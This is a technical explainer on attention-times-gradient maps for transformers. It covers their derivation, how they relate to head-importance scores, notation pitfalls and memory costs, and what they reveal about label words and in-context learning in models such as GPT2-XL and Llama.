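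Absolute values suit some settings, such as pruning, where the aim is to preserve the network's behavior and a large change in either direction is unwelcome. Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy with the absolute change in loss than with the signed change. They also pointed out that after enough training, the signed products average about zero over many examples. For this reason, an older pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage, ignored the first-order term and used the second-order one, which takes more computation. Absolute values don't cancel out. If the products are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so it still separates feature maps with large effects from those with small ones.

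Xu and colleagues had a similar problem. They average scores over whole steps of a written argument, so positive and negative scores within a step could cancel. They acknowledge that signed scores might reveal suppression, where one part of the text reduces the influence of another, but that this would require averaging positive and negative scores separately, which they left for future work.

These reasons apply to adding up or averaging scores, or to pruning. They don't apply to a map of one head on one prompt, where each cell holds a single number. Keeping the sign in such a map has no drawback, and a heatmap can show it with two colors. An unsigned map is adequate for finding the connections with the largest estimated effect, but it can't show whether a connection helped the model reach its answer.

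### Adding up the scores of a head

Signed scores can be added, and the totals have a meaning of their own. Take row i of a head. Its scores sum to

Σ_j A_ij (v_j · g_i) = (Σ_j A_ij v_j) · g_i = o_i · g_i

This follows from the definition of o_i. Adding up all the rows gives Σ_i o_i · g_i for the whole head. The worked example has one row, whose scores sum to −0.189. Computing o_i · g_i directly gives the same number: 0.6 × (−0.3775) + 0.1 × 0.3775 = −0.189.

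The sum of each column is also meaningful. Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to a value vector v_j is Σ_i A_ij g_i, so the scores in column j sum to the dot product of v_j with its own gradient. The negative of this sum estimates how the loss would change if the head received nothing from source j at any destination.

The total for a whole head is the core of a measure that predates these maps. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to know which heads a trained transformer can do without. They put a mask variable ξ_h in front of each head, so that the output of the attention layer becomes

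Σ_h ξ_h Att_h(x)

Here Att_h(x) is the output of head h on the input x, after multiplication by the head's output matrix. With ξ_h = 1 the head works normally, and with ξ_h = 0 it contributes nothing. In their removal experiments the variable has only these two values. To measure importance, they instead took the gradient of the loss with respect to ξ_h, as if it could vary smoothly, like a volume control. They defined the importance of a head as

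I_h = E_x |∂L/∂ξ_h| = E_x |Att_h(x)ᵀ ∂L/∂Att_h(x)|

where E_x is the average over many inputs. The second form follows from the chain rule, since ξ_h scales the whole output of the head. Read over all positions, the quantity between the bars is Σ_i o_i · g_i, the sum of the head's attention-times-gradient scores. Michel and colleagues take the output after the output matrix, whereas o_i is the output before it, but this makes no difference. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the same matrix, and the dot product is equal on both sides.

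In *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, a blog post about the paper, Michel (2020) presents the gradient as a substitute for removing heads one at a time. Changing ξ_h from 1 to 0 is a step of −1, so the predicted change in loss is −∂L/∂ξ_h. As with connections, one backward pass covers all 144 heads in BERT, or the 288 in a large translation model.

In the worked example, the estimated change in loss from removing the whole head is +0.189. Removing it actually raises the loss by 0.219, to 0.693, because an output of (0, 0) gives each answer a probability of one half. The scores of the three connections add up exactly to the head's score, but the effects of actual deletions are not additive. Deleting the label word and the text word separately changes the loss by 0.270 and −0.037, a total of 0.234 before rounding, while deleting both together changes it by 0.219. First-order scoring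 treats each connection as independent of the others, an assumption Molchanov and colleagues make explicitly for feature maps.

A mask variable also gives the most exact interpretation of a single score. If we multiply one attention weight A_ij by a variable ξ_ij, the gradient of the loss with respect to ξ_ij at ξ_ij = 1 is A_ij · ∂L/∂A_ij, which is the score. The score is therefore the rate at which the loss changes with proportional changes in the weight. Reducing the label word's weight by 1%, from 0.200 to 0.198, raises the loss by about 0.0023, and the estimate is almost perfect for a change this small. Reading the score as the effect of deleting the connection assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero.

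Michel and colleagues take the absolute value after adding up everything within the head and before averaging over inputs. They call this crucial, because inputs with large positive and large negative contributions would otherwise cancel. Connections can still cancel within a single input. Suppose a head has two connections that matter, with scores of −0.3 and +0.3. Its importance for that input is 0, while an unsigned map shows two bright cells. These results are consistent, because deleting either connection should change the loss, while deleting both should leave it roughly unchanged. But one can compute the head's importance only from the signed map. In the worked example, the absolute scores sum to about 0.26 instead of 0.19.

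### The same formula with a different matrix

Later papers often write this measure with the attention matrix where Michel and colleagues have the head's output. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, whose own method averages gradients over a range of attention weights, give the earlier measure as

I_h = E_x |A_hᵀ ∂L/∂A_h|

They define A_h as the matrix of attention weights and use H_h for the head's output, so their formula, taken literally, differs from the one in the 2019 paper. But if the product means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, the two formulas give the same number, because a head's scores sum to Σ_i o_i · g_i.

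The notation causes more trouble when the goal is a map instead of a single number per head. Wang and colleagues cite Michel and colleagues for the Taylor expansion and describe a score for each element of the attention matrix. *METER* follows them and writes that score as A_hᵀ ∂L/∂A_h. Read as ordinary matrix multiplication, this would multiply the weight of one connection by the gradient of another. In the worked example, it would produce a 3-by-3 grid instead of a row of three scores, with the correct scores on the diagonal. One cell off the diagonal would multiply the sink's weight of 0.70 by the label word's gradient of −1.133 to give −0.793, which is larger in size than any correct score but corresponds to no connection. With more than one destination, even the diagonal would hold column totals instead of individual scores.

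A map needs element-wise multiplication, which multiplies each attention weight only by its own gradient. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* shows this operation with the symbol ⊙ between the two matrices. Anyone implementing the score from a printed formula should use element-wise multiplication, even if the formula contains a transpose.

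## How is a map computed, and which choices change it?

The formula for a single connection leaves several choices open, so two people can apply it to the same model and prompt and get maps that differ in brightness, in which connections rank highest, and in which half of the grid contains the scores.

### The algorithm

For the film prompt, a map takes six steps:

1. Run the model on all 27 tokens and keep the attention matrix of every head in every layer.
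2. Choose a scalar, which is a single number computed from the output, such as the loss for "Positive" at the final token.
3. Run backpropagation from that number to get the gradient for every entry of every attention matrix.
4. Multiply each attention weight by its own gradient.
5. Combine the heads of each layer into one 27-by-27 map.
6. Average the scores over groups of connections, such as those from the label words to the final token.

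Steps 2 to 4 need only a few lines of code. A Stanford course notebook by Potts has a short PyTorch function that does the same for a model's input. It selects the output for a chosen class, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and returns the gradient multiplied by the input. For an attention map, the attention matrices replace the input.

The scalar should cover only the position where the model answers, but it is easy to choose the wrong one by accident. Training code usually averages the loss over every token in a text, and with that loss the film map would largely show how the model predicted words like "joy" and "dull". The answer's position may be hard to find when a model writes out its reasoning. Yuan, Shen and colleagues studied prompts such as "Let's think step by step" in *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2024). They noticed that the final answer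 didn't always come at the end of the output, so they searched for it with text patterns and computed the loss at that step.

For step 6, Wang and colleagues use three averages per layer. In the film prompt, these would cover the 26 connections into the two label words from earlier tokens, the 2 connections from the label words to the final token, and the other 323 connections between different tokens, which serve as a baseline. An average measures the strength of a typical connection in a group, not the group's total contribution. If the 2 connections to the final token scored 0.05 each and the 323 baseline connections scored 0.001 each, the first group's average would be 50 times as high, but the baseline's total would be more than three times as large.

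The last layer also distorts the averages, because only the final token's row can have nonzero scores there. The average into the label words is exactly 0, as are 299 of the 323 baseline scores. Part of the label words' lead over the baseline in that layer therefore comes from counting connections that cannot affect the answer.

### The choice of scalar

A map computed from the loss for the correct answer shows which connections helped or hindered that answer. Using the loss for the model's own answer instead shows which connections supported that answer, and this can be done without knowing the correct one. The map can also be computed from the logit of an answer or the difference between the logits of two answers.

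Both losses have a property that makes raw scores hard to compare. Write z_k for the logit of token k, p_k for its probability and c for the correct token. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Differentiating with respect to z_k gives the gradient used in the worked example:

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. In a choice between "Positive" and "Negative", let p be the probability of "Positive", the correct answer, and let d be its logit minus the logit of "Negative". The gradient at the two logits is −(1 − p) and 1 − p, so the chain rule gives

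∂L/∂A_ij = −(1 − p) · ∂d/∂A_ij

Every score in the map therefore contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. This factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

The small model from the worked example shows the effect. Suppose another component adds a fixed amount to the logit of "Positive", while the head keeps the same attention weights and value vectors. The label word adds 0.6 to the logit difference, and the text word subtracts 0.1 from it, however confident the model is. Their scores based on the loss change a great deal:

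| Probability of "Positive" | Factor 1 − p | Label word's score from the loss | Text word's score from the loss | Label word's score from the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.540 | +0.090 | +0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.300 | +0.050 | +0.6 |
| 0.6225 | 0.3775 | −0.227 | +0.038 | +0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.006 | +0.001 | +0.6 |

The score at 0.99 is correctly low: deleting the label word there would raise the loss by only about 0.008, because the model would still be 98% sure of "Positive". This does not mean that the label word contributes less to the output than it did at 0.50. Raw scores from different prompts depend on both the strength of a connection and the model's confidence in its answer, and a heatmap does not separate the two.

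With a full vocabulary, the factor remains. It is 1 minus the probability of the correct token, and it multiplies the difference between the correct logit's slope and a weighted average of the other logits' slopes.

This problem especially affects comparisons between right and wrong answers, since the model's confidence will usually differ between them. It also affects how Yuan and colleagues choose prompts. In one version of their method, they try several prompts on a question and accept the first whose scores exceed set thresholds. If the model used the same connections equally strongly with two prompts, the prompt that led to the more confident answer would get lower scores and might be rejected for that reason alone.

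Using the probability of an answer as the scalar, as Serrano and Smith did, doesn't prevent the shrinkage, because the factor becomes p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.50 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A single logit avoids the shrinkage, but it gives a large score to a source that raises every logit equally, like the fourth token added to the worked example. The difference of two logits avoids both problems and is the best choice for comparing prompts when there is an obvious rival answer, as in the film prompt. In open-ended text, the choice of rival is somewhat arbitrary. With a logit or a logit difference, the sign also flips, so a connection that supports the answer has a positive score.

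### Combining the heads

Wang and colleagues add up the signed scores of all heads in a layer and then take the absolute value:

I_l = | Σ_h A_h,l ⊙ ∂L/∂A_h,l |

Here l is the layer, h the head, and ⊙ means element-wise multiplication. The alternative is to take absolute values within each head and then add them:

I_l = Σ_h | A_h,l ⊙ ∂L/∂A_h,l |

*METER* takes absolute values within each head before adding the heads together, and Yuan and colleagues do the same before averaging over heads. For heatmaps of single prompts, they also average over layers.

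Suppose a layer has two heads. The connection from "Positive" to the final token scores −0.20 in one and +0.18 in the other, and the connection from "loved" scores −0.06 and −0.05. Adding the scores and then taking the absolute value gives 0.02 for "Positive" and 0.11 for "loved", so "loved" is more than five times as bright. Taking absolute values before adding gives 0.38 and 0.11, so "loved" is less than a third as bright.

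The signed sum estimates the effect of deleting a connection in all heads of the layer at once, so it suits claims about the layer as a whole. The sum of absolute values adds up the sizes of the separate effects, so opposing effects from different heads don't cancel out. This makes it useful for finding heads worth studying.

Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that both orders gave "quite similar results". But their results are averages over groups of connections and many inputs, where a few cases of cancellation may not matter much. They are therefore weak evidence that the two orders would agree on a single cell in a map of one prompt.

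*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text, removes negative gradients as noise before averaging the heads. It describes connections with large attention weights and large positive gradients as useful for the prediction. That interpretation suits gradients of a logit, but the paper uses gradients of a cross-entropy loss, which are negative for helpful connections. With a loss, removing negative gradients deletes the helpful connections and keeps the harmful ones unless the sign is reversed first.

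### Shares instead of scores

Many published values are shares of a total. Wang and colleagues plot the relative sizes of their three averages in each layer, and *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* also reports its results as proportions. The formulas in *METER* contain no division by a total, but its values for five groups of connections add up to about 1 in each results column, so they also appear to be shares.

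Dividing each score by the total for its prompt removes the factor 1 − p. In the worked example, the label word has 86% of the total absolute score and the text word 14%, at every level of confidence in the table. This works only if researchers divide each prompt's scores before averaging over prompts. If they average the raw scores first, a prompt answered with a probability of 0.50 counts 50 times as much as a similar one answered at 0.99, and the average mostly reflects the prompts on which the model was unsure.

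Shares also hide absolute changes. Suppose three groups have averages of 6, 3 and 1, which are 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. If the largest average falls to 3 and the others stay the same, the shares become 43%, 43% and 14%. Someone who sees only the percentages might conclude that the second and third groups had become stronger.

Another option is to divide each row by its total, so that the scores for each destination add up to 1. A row-normalised map shows where each token got the content that mattered, but it hides how much the destination mattered. A row with a total of 0.0001 looks as bright as one with a total of 0.5. In the last layer, the rows for positions 1 to 26 of the film prompt contain only zeros, so they cannot be normalised. The division also requires absolute values, because signed scores can add up to nearly zero, and dividing by such a small total produces huge numbers.

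### Notation

Papers write the same score in different ways. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find the relevant words in a long text and calls it the "Integrated Gradient" score. This name is easy to confuse with integrated gradients, a different method that averages gradients over many steps between a baseline and the actual value.

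| Work | Formula as printed | Meaning of entry (i, j) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | \|Σ_h A ⊙ ∂L/∂A\| | Flow from j to i |
| Yuan and colleagues | \|A ⊙ ∂L/∂A\| for each head | Flow from i to j |
| *METER* | Σ_h \|Aᵀ ∂L/∂A\| | Flow from j to i |
| Tang and colleagues | Aᵀ ⊙ \|∂L/∂A\| for each head | Flow between context token i and answer token j |

The flow from "Positive" to the final token is in cell (27, 9) if rows are destinations, but in cell (9, 27) under the definition that Yuan and colleagues print. To measure the flow from a question to the prompt phrase that follows it, they average the cells whose first index is in the question and whose second is in the phrase. In an ordinary attention matrix, all of those cells are above the diagonal, where the causal mask makes every weight 0, so anyone who copies the definition without transposing the matrix will get an average of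 zero.

*METER* uses the opposite direction, but it defines its group of remaining connections twice, with the source index first in one definition and second in the other. Its printed formula also uses a matrix product where it needs element-wise multiplication.

The element-wise formula that Tang and colleagues print transposes the weights but not the gradients. Read literally, it multiplies each connection's weight by the gradient of the reverse connection, which the causal mask blocks. It makes more sense to multiply first and then transpose the result, so that the source comes first. To test an implementation, one can find a single connection by hand, such as "Positive" to the final token, and check that its score equals its weight times its own gradient.

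### Memory

Keeping the attention matrices is expensive because each has an entry for every pair of tokens. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads, the number of entries is

4,096² × 32 × 32 ≈ 17.2 billion

The attention weights take about 34 GB at two bytes each, and their gradients take another 34 GB, in addition to the memory for the model. Doubling the length of the text quadruples both. The attention weights for the film prompt would take only 1.5 MB.

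Models normally avoid this with fused attention, which combines the steps of the calculation and never stores the full matrix. *FlashAttention* (2022) divides the matrix into blocks, computes them one at a time in a small, fast memory on the chip, and recomputes them during the backward pass. According to *FlashAttention-2* (2023), this uses 10 to 20 times less memory than saving the matrices, depending on the length of the text. However, the user then has no attention matrix to read or compute a gradient for.

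The simplest solution is to turn fused attention off. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documentation explains how to select the basic version, called "eager", and how to switch without reloading the model. This makes it possible to generate a long answer with fused attention and use eager attention only for the single pass that produces the map. Hugging Face's library also accepts custom attention functions that return the weights, but each needs a matching mask function. Without one, Hugging Face warns, the causal mask may disappear without an error message, which would show up as nonzero weights above the diagonal.

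Many studies keep their texts short. The passages in *METER* average 229 tokens, and the scene descriptions in *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* have at most 175 words, which allowed its experiments to run on two 48 GB graphics cards. Tang and colleagues wanted to use much longer texts, but even with eight 92 GB cards they could compute the scores for no more than 12,000 tokens. That limit is consistent with the memory required, since with 32 layers and 32 heads, the attention weights and gradients for 12,000 tokens take about 590 GB of the 736 GB available.

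They replaced the scores with the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's input vector, which takes far less memory. To justify this, they derived that the two measures are approximately proportional in a model with one attention module and no activation functions, and they plotted the measures against each other. This gradient gives one number per token, so it can help find irrelevant words but cannot show how information moves between tokens.

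The equations in *FlashAttention* allow a less drastic solution. Its backward pass computes the gradient of each attention weight as the dot product of v_j and g_i, the same identity as before, and multiplies it by the weight when computing the gradients for the queries and keys. The program therefore computes the scores briefly, one block at a time, and then discards them. Saving the queries, keys, values and output gradients is enough to recompute any score, up to rounding error. For 4,096 tokens and vectors of 128 entries, these saved tensors take about 4.3 GB across all 1,024 heads, a sixteenth of the memory needed for the full weights and gradients. Storing the final token's row of scores for every head adds only 8 MB.

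Some tools trace a prediction back through the model without a backward pass. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built an interactive program that does this with a single forward pass. For each head, it shows the attention weights next to a second map of how much each source contributed to the attention layer's output. They tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Computing these contributions avoids the extra memory that gradients need, but they differ from attention times gradient because they don't include the slope of the loss.

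## What do the maps show about label words and the final token?

The best-known result from attention-times-gradient maps concerns in-context learning. Wang and colleagues computed the maps for GPT2-XL, an open OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Connections into the label words scored highest in early layers, while connections from the label words to the final token, where the model answers, scored highest in later layers. They concluded that label words are "anchors" that collect information about the worked examples and later supply it to the final token.

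The prompts came from four classification datasets: film reviews (SST-2, two classes), question types (TREC, six), news topics (AGNews, four) and emotions in dialogue (EmoC, four). Each prompt had one worked example per class, followed by a test input. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 test inputs and averaged the results over five random seeds.

### Three averages and two hypotheses

The three averages that they computed for each layer have names:

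| Measure | Connections in the set | One of them in the film prompt |
|---|---|---|
| S_wp | From earlier tokens to the label words | "joy" to "Positive" |
| S_pq | From the label words to the final token | "Positive" to the last colon |
| S_ww | All others between different tokens | "loved" to the last colon |

In the subscripts, w stands for a word, p for a label word and q for the final token. S_ww serves as the baseline.

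On all four datasets, S_wp was high and S_pq low in the early layers. S_wp then gradually declined, and S_pq became the largest of the three. Both were usually above S_ww. With two examples per class instead of one, the curves looked much the same.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized from this that label words gather information from the worked examples in early layers, and that the model extracts that information from the label words in deep layers to form its answer. "Deep" here means roughly the second half of the layers, which in GPT2-XL is layers 25 to 48.

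### How much of the pattern is built in

In the last layer, S_wp is exactly 0 for any transformer and any prompt, because only the final token's attention row can affect the loss there. S_pq is not forced to 0, so some of its dominance in late layers is certain before anyone runs the experiment.

The problem also affects earlier layers. Information gathered at a label word in layer 47 can affect the answer only if the final token attends to that label word in layer 48, while information gathered there in layer 1 has 47 more layers to reach the final token.

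A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose all 48 layers are alike, so that the label words read the text equally strongly in each layer, and the final token reads the label words equally strongly in each layer. If the effects of the later readings add up, the gradient at a label word in layer l is proportional to the number of layers still to come, 48 − l. S_wp then falls in a straight line to 0 while S_pq stays constant. If the two are equal at layer 24, their shares are as follows:

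| Layer | S_wp | S_pq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 34% |
| 12 | 60% | 40% |
| 24 | 50% | 50% |
| 36 | 33% | 67% |
| 44 | 14% | 86% |
| 48 | 0% | 100% |

In this imaginary model, the shares shift from gathering to extracting even though no layer specialises in either. Wang and colleagues also plotted relative sizes, and identical layers would produce a gradual decline in S_wp. A much sharper switch, or an S_pq close to zero in the first layers, would be harder to explain with identical layers.

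A low S_pq at the start also has an architectural cause. In layer 1, the vector at "Positive" contains nothing from the review before it, because no attention has happened yet. That vector can supply the final token with the information that "Positive" is a possible answer, but not what sort of review it labeled. Information that travels from a review through a label word to the final token must reach the label word in an earlier layer than the one where it reaches the final token. The architecture guarantees this order, so tests should focus on whether this route matters more than others.

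S_ww mixes all destinations, so a better baseline would stay within one layer and, where possible, one destination. In the film prompt, the final token has connections from 26 earlier tokens, two of them label words. All 26 share the same gradient at the head's output, so comparing the two with the other 24 gives the label words no built-in advantage. For the early layers, one could compare the connections into a label word with those into other tokens of the same example, such as the colon before the label. Plotting raw scores instead of shares would show whether S_pq rises with depth or only looks larger because S_wp falls. A map of the same architecture with random weights would show how much of the pattern appears without training.

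### Isolating the label words

Besides using the map, Wang and colleagues tested the first hypothesis by isolating the label words. They set the attention weights from each label word to all earlier tokens to zero, rather than masking them, so that in the affected layers a label word could attend only to itself. They did this in either the first five layers or the last five, and isolated randomly chosen other words as a control. They ran the test on GPT2-XL and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

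Two measures compare the model's output before and after isolation. Label loyalty is how often the model chooses the same label. Word loyalty takes the five most probable next words before and after, and divides the number of words in both lists by the number in at least one. Isolating the label words in the first five layers lowered loyalty considerably. Isolating them in the last five layers made almost no difference, and neither did isolating random words. Varying the number of isolated layers did not change this pattern.

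Isolating the label words in the last five layers was almost certain to have little effect. In GPT2-XL these are layers 44 to 48, and isolation there does not erase the information that the residual stream at each label word has accumulated over the first 43 layers. Any information blocked in layer 44 would have had only four more layers to reach the final token, and isolation in layer 48 cannot change the answer at all. The effect would also be small in a model that gathered information at an even rate through all its layers.

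The comparison with random words in the first five layers doesn't have this flaw, because both sets of words lose their connections at the same depth and in the same crude way. If deletion were harmful only because it produces strange vectors, isolating random words should have been harmful too. The control therefore shows that these models depend more on the information label words receive in early layers than on the information a typical word receives there.

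Isolating the label words doesn't establish what information they were drawing on. For one AGNews article, the model's five most probable next words without isolation were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After isolation in the first five layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The model still ranked "World" highest among the four labels, so its label loyalty on this article was perfect, but none of its top five predictions was a label, and it seemed to have lost the cue to answer with one. Low word loyalty could arise because an isolated label word loses the content of its example, or because it loses only the context that marks it as the answer to a question.

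### Attention to labels and the answer

For the second hypothesis, Wang and colleagues asked whether the final token's attention to the label words predicts the model's answer. In each layer, they summed this attention across all heads and used each label word's total as that label's score. They compared the scores with the model's choices using the AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction.

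In the deep layers of both models, the AUC came close to 0.8. An AUC of 0.8 means that, if we pick one prompt the model answered with "Sports" and another it answered differently, the first has more attention on "Sports" about 80% of the time. The early layers were much less predictive. Wang and colleagues also kept a running total of each layer's AUC above 0.5, and most of the rise came in the middle and later layers. They call this total the accumulated contribution to the prediction, which is too strong a name for a sum of correlations.

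This test uses attention weights without gradients and looks only at the final token's row, so the structural objection to the map does not apply to it. However, it does not show which way causation runs. Attention to "Sports" might cause the model to answer "Sports", or the model might have already computed that answer before the final token attends to the matching word. Telling these apart requires changing the attention or the heads and checking whether the answer changes.

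When a label is a meaningful word such as "Positive", a model may classify a review without using the examples much. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the labels in SST-2 with "A" and "B", whose meaning in the task can only be learned from the examples. GPT2-XL and GPT-J scored close to chance, so the team switched to LLaMA-33B, a larger open model from Meta, which reached 83.0% accuracy with eight examples per class. Isolating the labels in early layers again did more damage than isolating them in late layers or isolating other tokens, and deep-layer attention to the labels again predicted the answer better. This is good evidence that label words play this role even when their meaning doesn't help, although it covers one model and one dataset.

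### Two applications

Wang and colleagues built practical methods on their hypothesis and presented their success as further support for it. The first method multiplies each attention weight from the final token to a label word by a learned factor, with a separate factor for every head, layer and label. GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads, so a task with two labels needs 2,400 factors. They trained the factors by gradient descent on four extra labelled examples per class and left the rest of the model unchanged.

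| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five examples per class | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
| One example per class, learned factors | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

(Accuracy in percent, from Wang and colleagues. AGNews articles are long, so its second row uses three examples per class.)

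The gain of almost 17 points is impressive, but it is a weak test of the map. It shows that changing these connections can change the answers, but not that the unmodified model relies on them. The comparison also lacks a version that trains the same number of factors on other connections, such as those from the colons. Some of the improvement may come from correcting a bias towards certain labels, which a factor for each label is well suited to do. On EmoC, the unmodified model got 15.44%, while guessing evenly among the four emotions would get 25%.

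The second application, compression, is a better test. In a decoder-only model, the vectors at the label words don't depend on later tokens, so one can compute them once and reuse them. Wang and colleagues kept the vectors at the label words and at formatting tokens, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", and discarded the examples' other vectors. GPT-J's accuracy was 55.59%, compared with 56.82% with the full prompt, and it chose the same label as with the full prompt 89% of the time.

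Two baselines help to interpret this result. The first gave GPT-J the label words and formatting as plain text, without the reviews or articles, and reached 40.83%, compared with 55.59% for the label-word vectors. Both versions included the label words, so the difference of almost 15 points must come from information the vectors had taken from the examples. The second baseline kept the formatting vectors and those of random other words. It reached 31.51%, or 52.34% for the best of 20 random draws. The best draw came close to the label words, so some other tokens hold much of the useful information too. The ranking was the same in GPT2-XL, where the label words reached 45.04% and the best random draw reached 41.72%.

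The label words were also insufficient by themselves. Without the formatting tokens, the model ranked common words like "the" above every label, and accuracy dropped sharply. The map emphasizes the label words but doesn't show this dependence on formatting tokens.

### When one vector is not enough

If label words store information about separate examples, the final token might combine it into a single description of the task, which researchers call a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the basic method of taking the vector at the final token of a prompt with examples and using it as a compact substitute for those examples. It conjectures that this vector forms as a weighted sum of the examples.

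A weighted sum may lose information about which input went with which answer, and a single task vector fails on some tasks, including categorisation tasks that require inferring the rule from several examples together. An attention-times-gradient map helped locate the missing information in LLaMA-7B. At layer 14 of 32, the map had strong connections to the final token from the positions where the examples state their answers. Patching the separate vectors at those positions restored categorisation where patching a single task vector had failed.

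This use of the map is more convincing than the comparison of S_wp and S_pq across layers, because an experiment that did not involve gradients confirmed what the map suggested. Layer 14 is also far from the top of the network, so the built-in advantage of S_pq should be moderate there.

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) used only causal interventions to reach a related two-stage description of in-context learning. It traced information from individual examples to the next token on five tasks in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google.

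### How the final token uses the test input

To choose between "Positive" and "Negative", the model has to compare the third film review with the first two, and because of the causal mask it can only do this near the end of the prompt. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, studied how models make this comparison at the final token. They tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on five datasets of sentences, with the labels replaced by the meaningless words "foo" and "bar".

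They identified twelve important heads in each model by removing heads one at a time and calculating how much each head's output raised the probability of the answer. Six of the heads favored "foo" and six favored "bar". Removing the six that favored the correct label reduced the average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so this drop suggests that the models now tend to choose the wrong label. Removing the "foo" heads also raised accuracy to over 99% when "bar" was correct. The heads therefore strongly affect the choice of label, which Wang and colleagues could not establish from a correlation.

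A small example in GPT2-large gives some idea of the mechanism. The prompt was "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", and the model correctly answered "foo". Yu and Ananiadou translated the vectors of one head into the vocabulary words closest to them:

- The value vector at the first "bar" was close to "BAR" and similar words, so it carried the label itself.
- The key vector at the same position was close to "love", "kisses" and "happiness", so it carried the meaning of the example's input.
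- The query vector at the final colon was close to "first", "1" and "one", so it carried the test input.

The dot product of query and key then measures how similar the test input is to each example, and the head copies the labels of similar examples. Yu and Ananiadou also swapped the two labels throughout the prompts of all five datasets. The "bar" heads' attention to "bar" rose by 91% in Llama and 86% in GPT-J, while the "foo" heads' attention to "foo" fell by 22% and 43%. Changes in the value vectors did not explain the new answers. So the attention weights seem to determine which label the model predicts, and the value vectors supply the label.

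The test input therefore influences how much weight the final token gives to each label word. An attention-times-gradient map has no entry for this influence. The score for the connection from "Positive" to the final token takes that weight as given. The effect of "loved" on the weight appears in earlier layers, in the connections from "loved" to the final token. Wang and colleagues count those connections in S_ww, the baseline among their three averages.

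Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, show how much this matters. They cut chosen connections in Llama 3 8B, which answered 68.55% of their test inputs correctly with four examples per prompt. They started from the first layer and extended the cut upwards, and they also cut equal numbers of random connections. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

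| Connections cut | First quarter of layers | First half | All layers | Random connections, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example text to the colon after it | −5.0 | −15.8 | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Test input to the final token | −13.9 | −21.1 | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Colon to the label word after it | −2.2 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Label words to the final token | −5.1 | −10.0 | −10.2 | −0.1 |

The connections from label words to the final token matter, since cutting them causes a drop of 10 points, while cutting random ones causes almost none. But the two largest drops come from cutting connections that belong to S_ww, the baseline. In the film prompt, 9 of these connections run from the example reviews to the colons before the labels, and 4 run from "I loved every minute" to the final token. If these 13 scored 0.05 each and the other 310 in the baseline scored 0.001 each, S_ww would be about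 0.003. If the two connections from the label words also scored 0.05 each, S_pq would be almost 17 times S_ww, even though 13 connections in the baseline were just as strong.

Cho and colleagues also compared the vectors at different tokens with those of a separate model designed to represent sentences. The vector at the colon before the label matched best, while the one at the label word was a rather poor representation of the text. They consider this an important supplement to the claim that label words collect the content of the examples. In their account, the model first summarises the text at the colon, then copies the summary to the label word, and at the final token retrieves labels whose summaries resemble the test input.

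Cutting the link between colon and label lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, which suggests that information can take other routes. For example, a label word can still attend to the review directly. Cutting the label words off from the final token also left accuracy almost 8 points higher than with no examples, so the examples must help in some other way too. Some of that help seems to pass from colon to colon, since cutting the connections between colons lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

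The timing is harder to reconcile with the map. The maps of GPT2-XL show S_pq dominating in late layers. In a different model, however, cutting the connections from the label words to the final token in the first half of the layers caused nearly all the drop in performance, and extending the cut to the second half added only 0.2 points. Cutting the late layers alone might have had a larger effect. Still, these results don't support the idea that the final token gets most of its information from the label words in late layers, and the map's structural bias is an obvious possible explanation for the discrepancy.

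### Knowing the options and choosing one

A connection from a label word to the final token could help the model limit its answer to "Positive" or "Negative", rather than a word like "The", or it could help the model choose between the two labels. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call the first task recognition and the second task learning, and found that largely different attention heads perform them.

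One study classified heads by what they add to the residual stream at the final token. A task-recognition head writes mainly in directions that correspond to the label words in general, while a task-learning head writes in a direction that separates the correct label from the others. In Llama 3 8B, the recognition heads overlapped considerably with the induction heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in the top 20% for task recognition, but only around the middle for task learning. The task-learning heads attended more to the test input.

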